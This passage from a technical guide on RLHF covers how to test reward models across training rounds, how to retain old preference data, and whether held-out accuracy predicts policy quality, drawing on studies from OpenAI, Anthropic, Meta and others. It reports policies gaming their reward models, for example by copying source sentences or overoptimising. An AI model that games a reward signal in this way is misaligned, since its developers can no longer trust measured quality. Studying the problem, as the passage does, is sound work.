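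A test set drawn from the exploratory method's own data would have been misleading, because the method always picks the pair with the highest variance out of the 120 that sixteen responses can form. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral." People would find the most informative pair much easier to judge, so chosen pairs aren't always harder than average.

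### Keeping a separate random sample

The safest approach is to let active learning choose the training pairs and to test on a small random sample from the current policy, as described in the previous section. The developer draws a new sample in every round and reports its accuracy separately from accuracy on the chosen pairs. The developer should also take these precautions:

- Before selection starts, keep the test prompts, and any related ones, out of the selection pool.
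- Sample the test responses with the settings that policy training will use. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* sampled more varied responses for labelling than for its final evaluation, which is sensible for learning but would distort a test.
- Mix the test pairs into the labellers' normal queue, so that the same people judge them without knowing which are for testing.
- Label every pair in the sample, including dull or obvious ones. Dropping them would bring the selection bias back.

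In a small round, a random test sample of 1,000 pairs can use more labels than active learning saves. If active learning saves a third of the labels, as it did for Melo and colleagues on Reddit summaries, a round that would have needed 20,000 random labels needs about 13,400 chosen ones. Adding 1,000 for testing still leaves a saving of 5,600. In a round of 2,000, the saving is only 660 labels, fewer than the 1,000 used for testing. The developer could then use 300 test labels and accept a standard error of 2.5 points, or choose all the pairs at random.

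The developer can also use the labels on random pairs to check whether active learning is worth continuing. After five rounds, there are 5,000 of these pairs. The developer can train one reward model on 4,000 of them and another on 4,000 pairs that active learning chose in the same rounds. The remaining 1,000 random pairs provide a fair test of both models.

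## Which preference data to collect and keep

After each round, a developer has to decide whether to pay for more comparisons and whether to keep the old ones in the reward model's training data, give them less weight, or remove them. Next-round tests can inform both decisions. The published experiments mostly favour collecting new comparisons and keeping the old ones, but few separate the effect of the data's age from the effect of its amount.

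### Early evidence on fresh comparisons

OpenAI ran the first experiment of this kind on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four responses to each prompt. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the responses. In the online version, labellers judged the current policy's responses throughout training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels so far. After the initial batch, they collected three-quarters of the remaining labels in the first half of policy training.

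Fresh labels made no difference on the two style tasks, which were to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone or with vivid description. With 5,000 labels each, the online policy won 50% of comparisons with the offline one on tone and 52% on description. On summaries, with 60,000 labels each, the online policy won 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may need very little data. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 offline labels also hardly improved the policies on those tasks.

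The summary results are noisier than their sampling error suggests. Each was measured on 1,024 articles, which gives a sampling error of only about 1.5 points, but training runs also differ by chance. On Reddit posts, the online policy with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except by chance differences between training runs. A single result of 64% could also be partly luck, though the similar result on news articles makes that less likely.

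Fresh labels also made quality control harder. By the time the team's labelling contractor identified a poor labeller, some of that person's labels could already have gone into the reward model. The finished policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and the team did not notice this in time to correct it. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead and retraining the reward model from scratch on all the labels collected so far.

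### Anthropic's equal-sized comparison

Anthropic's online policies of 2022 did better than its earlier ones, but they had also benefited from about 20% more data and better training settings. To isolate the effect of the online data, the team trained two reward models on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the starting model. The other used about 15,000 each from the starting model, selected responses and updated policies. The team then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model.

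The second reward model's training data in effect replaced about 29,000 old comparisons with 29,000 newer ones, and the swap helped. That is good evidence for collecting new comparisons but weaker evidence for dropping old ones, because no third arm kept all 44,000 old comparisons and added the newer ones. The prompts also differed, since each policy trained partly on the prompts from its own reward model's comparisons, so some of the benefit may have come from training on later conversations. Each arm also had only one training run, which matters given how much OpenAI's runs varied.

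### Four simulated rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests retention rules directly. In each of four rounds, the current policy, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. The experimenters trained a reward model with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs), then trained the policy against it, starting again from the original model each time. They compared three rules for the reward model's training data:

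- Latest only: use the 1,000 comparisons from the current round.
- Sample: use 1,000 comparisons drawn equally from all rounds so far, so 250 from each by round 4.
- Keep all: use everything, which comes to 4,000 comparisons by round 4.

Keeping all the preference data gave the highest gold scores, particularly when the policy had moved between 50 and 200 nats from its starting point. The ranking was the same by the second round. All three rules did much better than a single round of training, in which the gold score collapsed and turned negative beyond about 200 nats.

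The sample rule is the most informative of the three because it changes the mix of rounds without changing the amount of data. It did only slightly better than using the latest round alone, so most of the advantage of keeping everything seems to come from having four times as many comparisons, not from their variety. Even the small difference between the sample rule and the latest round is uncertain, since the latest-only arm had four random seeds and the others had eight.

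Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every rule. Retaining data also didn't correct a policy that had already overoptimised. In runs that used the sample rule but continued from the latest policy instead of restarting, the policy overoptimised in round 2 and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4.

The paper also reports results from keeping old reward models instead of old data. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models so far did about as well as using the newest one. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest had come close by round 4 to the results of keeping all the data. Keeping old models could suit a developer who has to delete old conversations but is allowed to keep the models trained on them.

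Two features of the simulation favour old data. The gold model's judgements never change, so old labels stay valid. And because the policy restarts from the original model each round, its first responses each round resemble those in the round 1 comparisons. A developer who continues training from the latest policy has less use for those comparisons. The simulated policies also moved much further than most real ones do; Anthropic's, for example, had moved about 25 nats.

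### What developers keep

Meta trained Llama 3's reward models on comparisons from every round but trained its policy mainly on the latest batches, because recent responses are closer to what the policy writes. Old comparisons can still be useful to a reward model because it only has to judge the responses, and correct judgements of poor answers remain correct. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the policy's own probabilities of writing the two responses in each comparison, so training on answers it would no longer write is largely wasted effort.

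Nie and colleagues divided the data similarly for Meta's character chatbots. Their published accuracy matrix includes no reward model trained without the old batches, so it can't show whether keeping them helped. For the policy, they ran an A/B test comparing training prompts from the latest version's traffic with prompts from earlier versions. The latest prompts increased engagement per active user by 10.6% and the regularity of engagement by 1.6%.

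*EmbodiedMind* (2026), a training method for AI agents that act in physical or simulated environments, fine-tunes the reward model each round on that round's data alone, so earlier rounds influence the model only through its existing weights. The method works through its tasks in batches, one per round, and returns to the first batch after the last, partly to limit forgetting. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, collects no new labels and uses a public reward model throughout. It has no preference data from earlier rounds to manage, but the reward model can still lose accuracy as the policy changes.

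### When to keep, reweight or drop old rounds

The labels on old comparisons may no longer match people's judgements, or the responses may no longer resemble the current policy's. Relabelling a sample of old pairs, as described earlier, distinguishes between these two faults.

| Situation | What to do with old comparisons |
|---|---|
| People still judge old pairs the same way | Keep them all for the reward model |
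| New instructions changed the answers on one topic | Relabel or drop that topic's pairs and keep the rest |
| Judgements are drifting on most topics | Give older rounds less weight |
| The comparisons train the policy directly | Use mainly the latest rounds |
| Training on everything costs too much | Take a sample from every round |

Discounting older data is a mild form of dropping it. If the developer gives each round half the weight of the round after it, four equal-sized rounds carry about as much information as 2.6 unweighted ones. This loss may be worth accepting, because Son and colleagues found that their discounted training matched ordinary training when preferences had not drifted and did better when they had. A sliding window, which uses only the last few rounds at full weight, is simpler and suits a sudden change, such as a new set of instructions.

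If only the responses have changed, importance weights are the more targeted correction, but they are harder to apply to several rounds than to one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that a single known policy wrote all the old responses and leaves data from several policies to future work. If rounds are pooled, the denominator of each weight would be the average of the old policies' probabilities for the pair, weighted by round size, so the developer would have to compute the probability of every old response under every old policy. The paper's error bound also grows in proportion to the largest weight. If that weight rises from 1 to 10, the developer needs about 100 times as many comparisons to keep the same bound.

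Keeping data from old rounds can also stop a reward model from swinging between opposite mistakes. Suppose a reward model penalises length. A heavy penalty makes the policy's answers so short that labellers start to favour longer ones, while a light penalty makes them so long that labellers favour shorter ones. Suppose also that training a policy with penalty p yields comparisons whose best-fitting penalty is 10 − 0.9p. Starting with no penalty and refitting on only the latest round gives penalties of 10, 1, 9.1 and 1.8. If refitting on all rounds averages their best-fitting penalties, the results are 10, 5.5, 5.35 and 5.31, which quickly approach 5.26, where the penalty stops changing.

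This is an example of performative prediction, where using a model changes the data it is later trained on. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that methods using datasets from earlier retraining can converge faster than is possible with the latest dataset alone. That guarantee covers the worst case, and in an easier case old data can slow convergence. Suppose the best-fitting penalty were 1 + 0.9p, where p is the current penalty. Starting from 0, the penalty would climb steadily towards 10. After four rounds, it would have reached 3.4 if each round used only the latest data, but only 1.9 if each round used all the data so far. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) derives how keeping past model-generated data changes the speed of convergence, for simpler models than those used in RLHF. Neither result establishes which case applies to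 a given reward model, so the developer has to test it.

### Why a random split favours old data

In the running example, suppose the developer has finished round 2 and is deciding whether to keep round 1. This table adds invented figures for a second model, trained on round 2 alone. The round 3 results arrive only after the decision:

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Random split of rounds 1–2 | Round 3 |
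|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–2 | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| Round 2 only | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 61% |

Keeping round 1 scores 5.5 points higher on the random split, and 5 of those points come from the round 1 test comparisons. Half of the test measures accuracy on responses that the policy no longer writes. On round 3, dropping round 1 is slightly better. A random split will usually favour a candidate that has trained on every round in the test over one that hasn't.

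*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) reports a case where choosing data by the reward model's test results alone would have led to a worse policy. The method updates a policy and a reward model in turn without new human labels. Training the reward model only on data from the first stage did not significantly reduce its test performance, but the policy lost 6.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.5 on ArenaHard, two benchmarks of chat quality. Training it only on comparisons between successive versions of the policy reduced its test performance slightly, but the policy's scores fell less.

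A next-round test can err in the other direction, by making early data look unnecessary when it is still needed. The test uses responses from a finished policy, but the reward model has to guide the policy throughout training. If the policy restarts from the original model each round, a reward model trained without round 1 data may steer it badly at first, and the next-round comparisons will contain few responses that reveal this. Developers who restart their policies should therefore also test on pairs from several checkpoints during training.

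### Comparing retention rules on past rounds

A developer with a few completed rounds can find out which rule would have worked best so far:

1. Choose a few rules in advance, such as keeping everything, keeping the last two rounds, and halving the weight of each older round.
2. Go back to each past round from the third onwards. For every rule, train a reward model only on the data that existed before that round, and repeat with at least three random seeds.
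3. Test all of these models on the whole of the round in question and record the differences between rules.
4. Add a version of the keep-all rule cut down at random to the size of the smallest rule's data. This separates the effect of older data from the effect of more data.
5. Check the leading rule on the permanent test slices from old rounds, especially for rare or sensitive topics.
6. Before making an expensive or irreversible change, train one policy with each of the two best rules and have people compare their responses.

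Testing starts at the third round because only one round of data precedes the second, so the rules would all select the same data. Six rounds therefore give four tests. Testing three rules with three seeds each would take 36 reward models, plus another 12 for the cut-down version, so it may make sense to use a smaller base model and then confirm the best rule at full size.

If a round has 20,000 comparisons and exactly one of two models is correct on 15% of them, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.3 points. The bigger uncertainty is whether the next round will resemble the past ones. A rule that wins by one point in all four tests is a better choice than one that wins by eight in one test and loses by one in each of the other three, even though the second has a slightly higher total.

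The comparison is also biased against the rule the developer actually used, because each past policy learned to exploit the errors of the reward model it trained against. If the developer kept everything, a small advantage for dropping data is weak evidence, and an advantage for keeping it is stronger evidence than it looks. When two rules perform about equally, keeping the data is safer because the developer can exclude it later. Either way, the developer should archive old comparisons instead of deleting them.

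### When to collect again, and when to stop

During policy training, the developer needs to know when the reward model has become too unreliable to continue. One option is to label 200 random pairs from each saved checkpoint and pause training if the reward model's accuracy on them falls below a floor chosen beforehand. With a floor of 60%, a reward model whose true accuracy is 68% would trigger a pause at about 1% of checks, and one whose true accuracy is 55% would trigger a pause at about 92%. The same labels can later be used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues collected validation labels at a constant rate during training to see how often people preferred the current policy to the starting one, then added them to the reward model's training data.

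Deciding when to end collection altogether is harder. *EmbodiedMind* includes an optional rule that stops training after a set number of consecutive rounds without a significant improvement on validation data. Such a rule can stop training too early if the test set is too small to show that real improvements are significant. Suppose each round truly raises accuracy by two percentage points, and the developer tests on 1,000 comparisons, with exactly one of the old and new models correct on 15% of them. The test will miss the improvement about 63% of the time. If the two tests are independent, a rule that stops after two misses in a row has about a 40% chance of stopping training after the first two rounds.

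It is better to decide first what improvement in accuracy would justify the cost of a round, say two percentage points. After each round, the developer trains reward models with and without the previous batch, using equal numbers of comparisons, and measures how much the batch raises accuracy on the new round's data. Collection stops when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that improvement is below two points for two rounds in a row. Under this rule, a noisy result leads to more data instead of a premature stop. If each batch costs far more than the training it supports, the developer can set a higher threshold.

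Waiting for a second round's result before ending collection matters because one batch can be unrepresentative. On Meta's static chats, adding the October batch did not improve accuracy on the November batch. Stopping after that result would have ended collection in November, but adding the November batch then raised accuracy on the December batch by 6.4 points. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports a plateau after three rounds, but it used small models and 1,000 comparisons per round, so its result is a poor guide to how many rounds a larger project needs.

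In theory, collection can end when the reward model is performatively stable. *Performative Prediction* (2020) defines a stable model as one that already best fits the data its own use produces, so retraining would not change it. To check for this, a developer can train a policy against the reward model, label a new set of the policy's responses, retrain the reward model with half of them and test whether accuracy improves on the other half. In the running example, adding round 3 raised accuracy on that round from 60% to 66%, so the reward model was far from stable. The theory guarantees that repeated retraining will converge only if small changes in the model cause small changes in the data, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* points out that policy training generally breaks this condition.

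A stable reward model can still be bad, because new comparisons can't correct a flaw that all the policy's responses share, such as the bulleted lists in the earlier example. Before ending collection, the developer should therefore have people compare some of the policy's responses with responses from older policies or a different model.

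## Whether held-out accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy

Testing a reward model on the next round comes closer to the conditions it will face, but still measures only the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Most studies find that policy quality rises with this accuracy, though a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. How closely the two are related depends on which pairs are in the test and how the developer uses the scores.

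### Accuracy and policy quality in a simulation

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as imperfect versions of it. For each of the 90 pairings, they measured the imperfect model's accuracy, optimised a policy against that model, and compared the policy's gain in gold score with the gain from optimising against the gold model directly.

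They optimised in two ways, using best-of-N selection and PPO. Best-of-N selection samples N responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. PPO trains the policy, here without a KL penalty.

| Relation between accuracy and policy quality | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation (compares rankings) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
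| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row shows how highly the policy trained with the most accurate reward model ranked among the nine policies. The score would be 1 if that policy always came first, 0.5 if it always came second, and about 0.31 if it were picked at random. So choosing by accuracy is much better than choosing at random, but it often misses the best policy.

Wen and colleagues call the relation between held-out accuracy and policy quality weak. It would probably be even weaker among the reward models that a developer seriously considers, because those differ less in accuracy than models trained on deliberately corrupted labels.

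### Which test pairs predict best

One of their results seems to count against on-policy testing. When the test responses came from the model they were optimising, the Spearman correlation for best-of-N was 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original mixture of responses. For PPO it was 0.65, compared with 0.61, a difference within the noise.

This is weak evidence about splitting by round, though. The responses came from the policy before optimisation, so they resemble the last round more than the next one. The reward models also differed only in how many random label errors they had trained on. None was out of date for a particular policy, which is the fault a next-round test is meant to detect.

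The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted policy quality best when the preferred response was of middling quality and the rejected one was poor. For PPO, it predicted best when the preferred response was among the best and the rejected one was middling. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO pushing the policy further towards high-ranking responses. This is a reason to test on later rounds, where the responses are usually better.

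Matching the prompts helped less consistently. With best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with mathematics results. With PPO the correlation was only 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts predicted mathematics results better, at 0.31. Different kinds of prompt may affect each other during PPO training. If so, developers can't rely on per-topic accuracy to predict which topics the policy will improve on.

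Calibration error predicted policy quality very poorly, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. It may still help diagnose an outdated reward model, but it didn't help choose between these ten.

### What a given accuracy implies in theory

In the simplest theoretical case, a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus independent noise. High scores are then partly luck, so when selection raises the score by one point, true quality rises by only a fraction d of a point. Wen and colleagues relate d to accuracy numerically, assuming that quality and noise are both normally distributed. For an accuracy of a, their equations simplify to

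d = sin²(π(a − 0.5)),

where π is the number 3.14…, not a policy.

| Accuracy | True gain per point of score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the true ranking, so a developer would have to remove label noise before using the formula. Under the formula, a ten-point drop between rounds can still matter a great deal, since going from 70% to 60% loses more than two-thirds of the true gain.

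The experiments only partly fit this curve. With one gold model, the true score hardly fell as best-of-N selection intensified. With another, it fell for nearly all the imperfect reward models, including some with similar accuracy. The formula assumes that errors are equally large everywhere, but a real reward model may make its largest errors on the responses it scores highest.

### Training reward models on the policy's own responses

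Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, varied the source of the training responses, which is closer to what happens between rounds. The training pairs came from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses, for the rest. A gold reward model labelled all the pairs.

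| On-policy share of training prompts | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Score variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

Accuracy on other models' responses ranks the 0% model first and the 100% model last, while accuracy on the policy's own responses reverses those positions. Razin and colleagues then trained policies against each reward model for six passes through the prompts, with three runs each. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy worked poorly for training and tended to cause overoptimisation, so a developer who chose by off-policy accuracy would have picked a bad reward model.

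The last column is the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, after putting all the models' scores on a common scale. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank these five models in the same order, so this comparison alone can't show which of the two explains the differences in policy quality.

### How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

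Suppose there are ten prompts, each with one good and one bad response, and a policy writes the two equally often. Reward model P always scores the good response higher, but only by 0.02. Reward model Q scores the two responses a full point apart, but on three prompts it scores the bad one higher. P is 100% accurate and Q is 70% accurate.

If p is the probability of the higher-scored response, and training adjusts its log-odds directly, a step of size 1 adds

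p(1 − p) × (difference in scores).

The first step therefore adds 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 with P and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 with Q. This is how often the policy writes the good response, averaged over the ten prompts:

| Reward model | Start | 1 step | 20 steps | 180 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 70.0% | 100% |
| Q | 50% | 52.5% | 67.6% | 69.8% | 70% |

P produces a better policy than Q if training runs for more than about 180 steps. But developers often stop early, to save money or avoid overoptimisation, and at 20 steps Q's policy is much better.

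Multiplying all of P's scores by 50 would solve the problem here. The problem is harder to solve if P also gives very different scores to responses that this policy never writes, because putting the scores on a common scale then leaves the differences between the policy's own responses small.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The time needed to raise average true quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum time tenfold. To test this, they shrank the differences between the gold reward model's scores without changing any ranking. The resulting sixth model was 100% accurate with a variance of 0.111, and it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes, one learned reward model improved the policy more than the gold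 model did. With longer training, the policies trained with learned models stopped improving sooner than the one trained with the gold model, and their true quality could fall.

Across the six models, the correlation with true improvement after one pass was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for on-policy accuracy. The negative figure is largely due to the artificial model, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, but six models are too few to recommend that particular formula.

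High reward variance doesn't help if the reward model ranks responses incorrectly. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most for every starting policy, but the model was inaccurate and true quality didn't rise to match. The best reward model also differed between starting policies. A developer therefore has to measure variance again in each round, particularly since a trained policy's responses may become more alike.

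### Best-of-N selection and full training

The difference between best-of-N and PPO is clearer in a larger test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which reward models usually have to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. In the best-of-N test, 113 reward models chose among 16 responses from the same policy on tasks including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

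Seventeen reward models were each used to train the same policy with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A policy trained with direct preference optimisation on the same preference data scored 60.3, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 mostly produced policies about as good. A low benchmark score roughly predicted a poor policy, but above about 50, higher scores brought little further improvement.

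Best-of-N is easier to predict partly because the responses still come from the original policy. By a standard formula that Wen and colleagues use, picking the best of 16 responses moves the output distribution by log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats, while Anthropic's trained policies had moved about 25 nats. A test on the original policy's responses is therefore much more relevant to best-of-N than to a long training run.

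Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model's lineage affects how well it trains the policy. The policy was Tulu 3, and some of the reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares Tulu 3's base model and differs only in its later training. Even so, these reward models often failed to improve the policy, including some with the highest benchmark scores. Changing the KL penalty didn't remove the effect. Results were also worse when the reward model had trained on a different mixture of prompts from the one used in PPO.

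The experiments don't establish why lineage matters so much. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. In a project with several rounds, a developer who moves the policy to a new base model should likewise train a new reward model from that base, even if the old one still scores well on held-out pairs.

### Results from 2026

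More recent work mostly confirms that accuracy is not enough to predict policy quality. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a verdict. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Each then supplied the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may partly explain the difference.

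Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why two reward models with the same number of errors can have very different effects. Training generally lowers the probability of a response that scores below the policy's current average, so exactly how low it scores rarely matters. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect at first. Some errors can even help. If a mediocre response is much more common than an excellent one, the policy can get stuck on it, and scoring the mediocre response too low helps prevent this.

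They used this analysis to design accuracy measures that weight each error by how much harm it is likely to do. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak. The measures refine on-policy testing, since the harm an error does depends on what the current policy writes.

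Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, are more optimistic. Their benchmark tests whether reward models correctly score responses by what an individual user wants, and they describe it as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will affect a policy. Its ranking of six reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with at most 0.14 for earlier personalised benchmarks. But with six models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so these results could easily be due to chance. Thousands of test pairs make the measured accuracy of each model precise, but they don't make up for having so few models to compare.

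### Warnings from Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's split-half experiment, described at the start, detects a problem that held-out accuracy can't. Two reward models trained on random halves of the same data should have almost the same held-out accuracy, and neither accuracy changes while a policy trains. Yet Bai and colleagues found that the two models' scores agreed only for about the first 150,000 responses scored during policy training.

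The specific number won't apply to other projects. Bai and colleagues ran the test with policies and reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust. They also trained each reward model on only half the data, so one trained on all of it might have stayed robust for longer.

Meta's reward models overstated how much its character chatbots improved, even when training went well. Before the chatbots launched, Nie and colleagues compared successive versions using people and a reward model. People preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 53.6% to 57.6% of the time.

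Version 12, described earlier, was a much worse case. Its win rate under the reward model was 70.7% on user traffic but below 50% on internal traffic. With real users, it barely changed the regularity of engagement and reduced the amount per active user, whereas version 11 had raised regularity by 4.47% and the amount per active user by 18.2%.

Nie and colleagues keep the win rate below 65%. They now also aim for about 60% and treat a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. These limits are sensible for their product, but they are based on eight launched versions and one clear failure. The paper is also unclear about what the gap measures. The main text describes win rates on two sets of prompts, while a caption describes reward models trained on two kinds of traffic. If the caption is right, version 12 is another example of separately trained reward models disagreeing.

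Some faults in a policy don't come from the reward model, so testing the reward model wouldn't predict them. When Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before scoring it, the policy's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

### What to report beside accuracy

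A developer can report four other results in each round, most of which need few or no extra labels:

- **On-policy accuracy.** Use random pairs from the policy that is about to train, and repeat the test on later checkpoints. Give the accuracy on the best responses separately, because PPO moves the policy towards them.
- **Score variance.** Sample about ten responses to each of several hundred training prompts, calculate the variance of the scores for each prompt, and average the results. Put different reward models on the same scale first.
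- **Agreement between reward models.** Train two on separate halves of the conversations, use one to train the policy, and plot both models' scores as training continues. Record the KL divergence at which they separate.
- **Human comparison of policies.** Have people compare the new policy with the previous one on fresh conversations, without telling them which is which.

The variance of a reward model's scores can be measured without labels, but it can be high for bad reasons, such as scores that depend heavily on length. It is most useful for choosing between reward models with similar on-policy accuracy. Nie and colleagues also use it to choose training prompts, favouring those where the scores of the policy's responses vary widely. Choosing prompts with low average scores had worked badly, because longer conversations tended to score lower regardless of quality, and role-play and romantic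 chats ended up over-represented by a factor of four.

Agreement between two reward models is weaker evidence than disagreement because both may be making the same mistake. Splitting the data by labeller instead of at random would make some shared mistakes less likely, but both models would still be trained on responses from the same policies.

The human comparison is the only one of the four that measures the policy directly, but it can take many labels. If people truly prefer the new policy 55% of the time, a developer needs about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% significance level. If the true rate is 52.5%, the top of the range in Meta's pre-launch tests, the developer needs about 3,100. In multi-turn tests, Nie and colleagues continue each conversation from a randomly chosen response, regardless of which one the annotator preferred,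 so that the history doesn't favour either policy.
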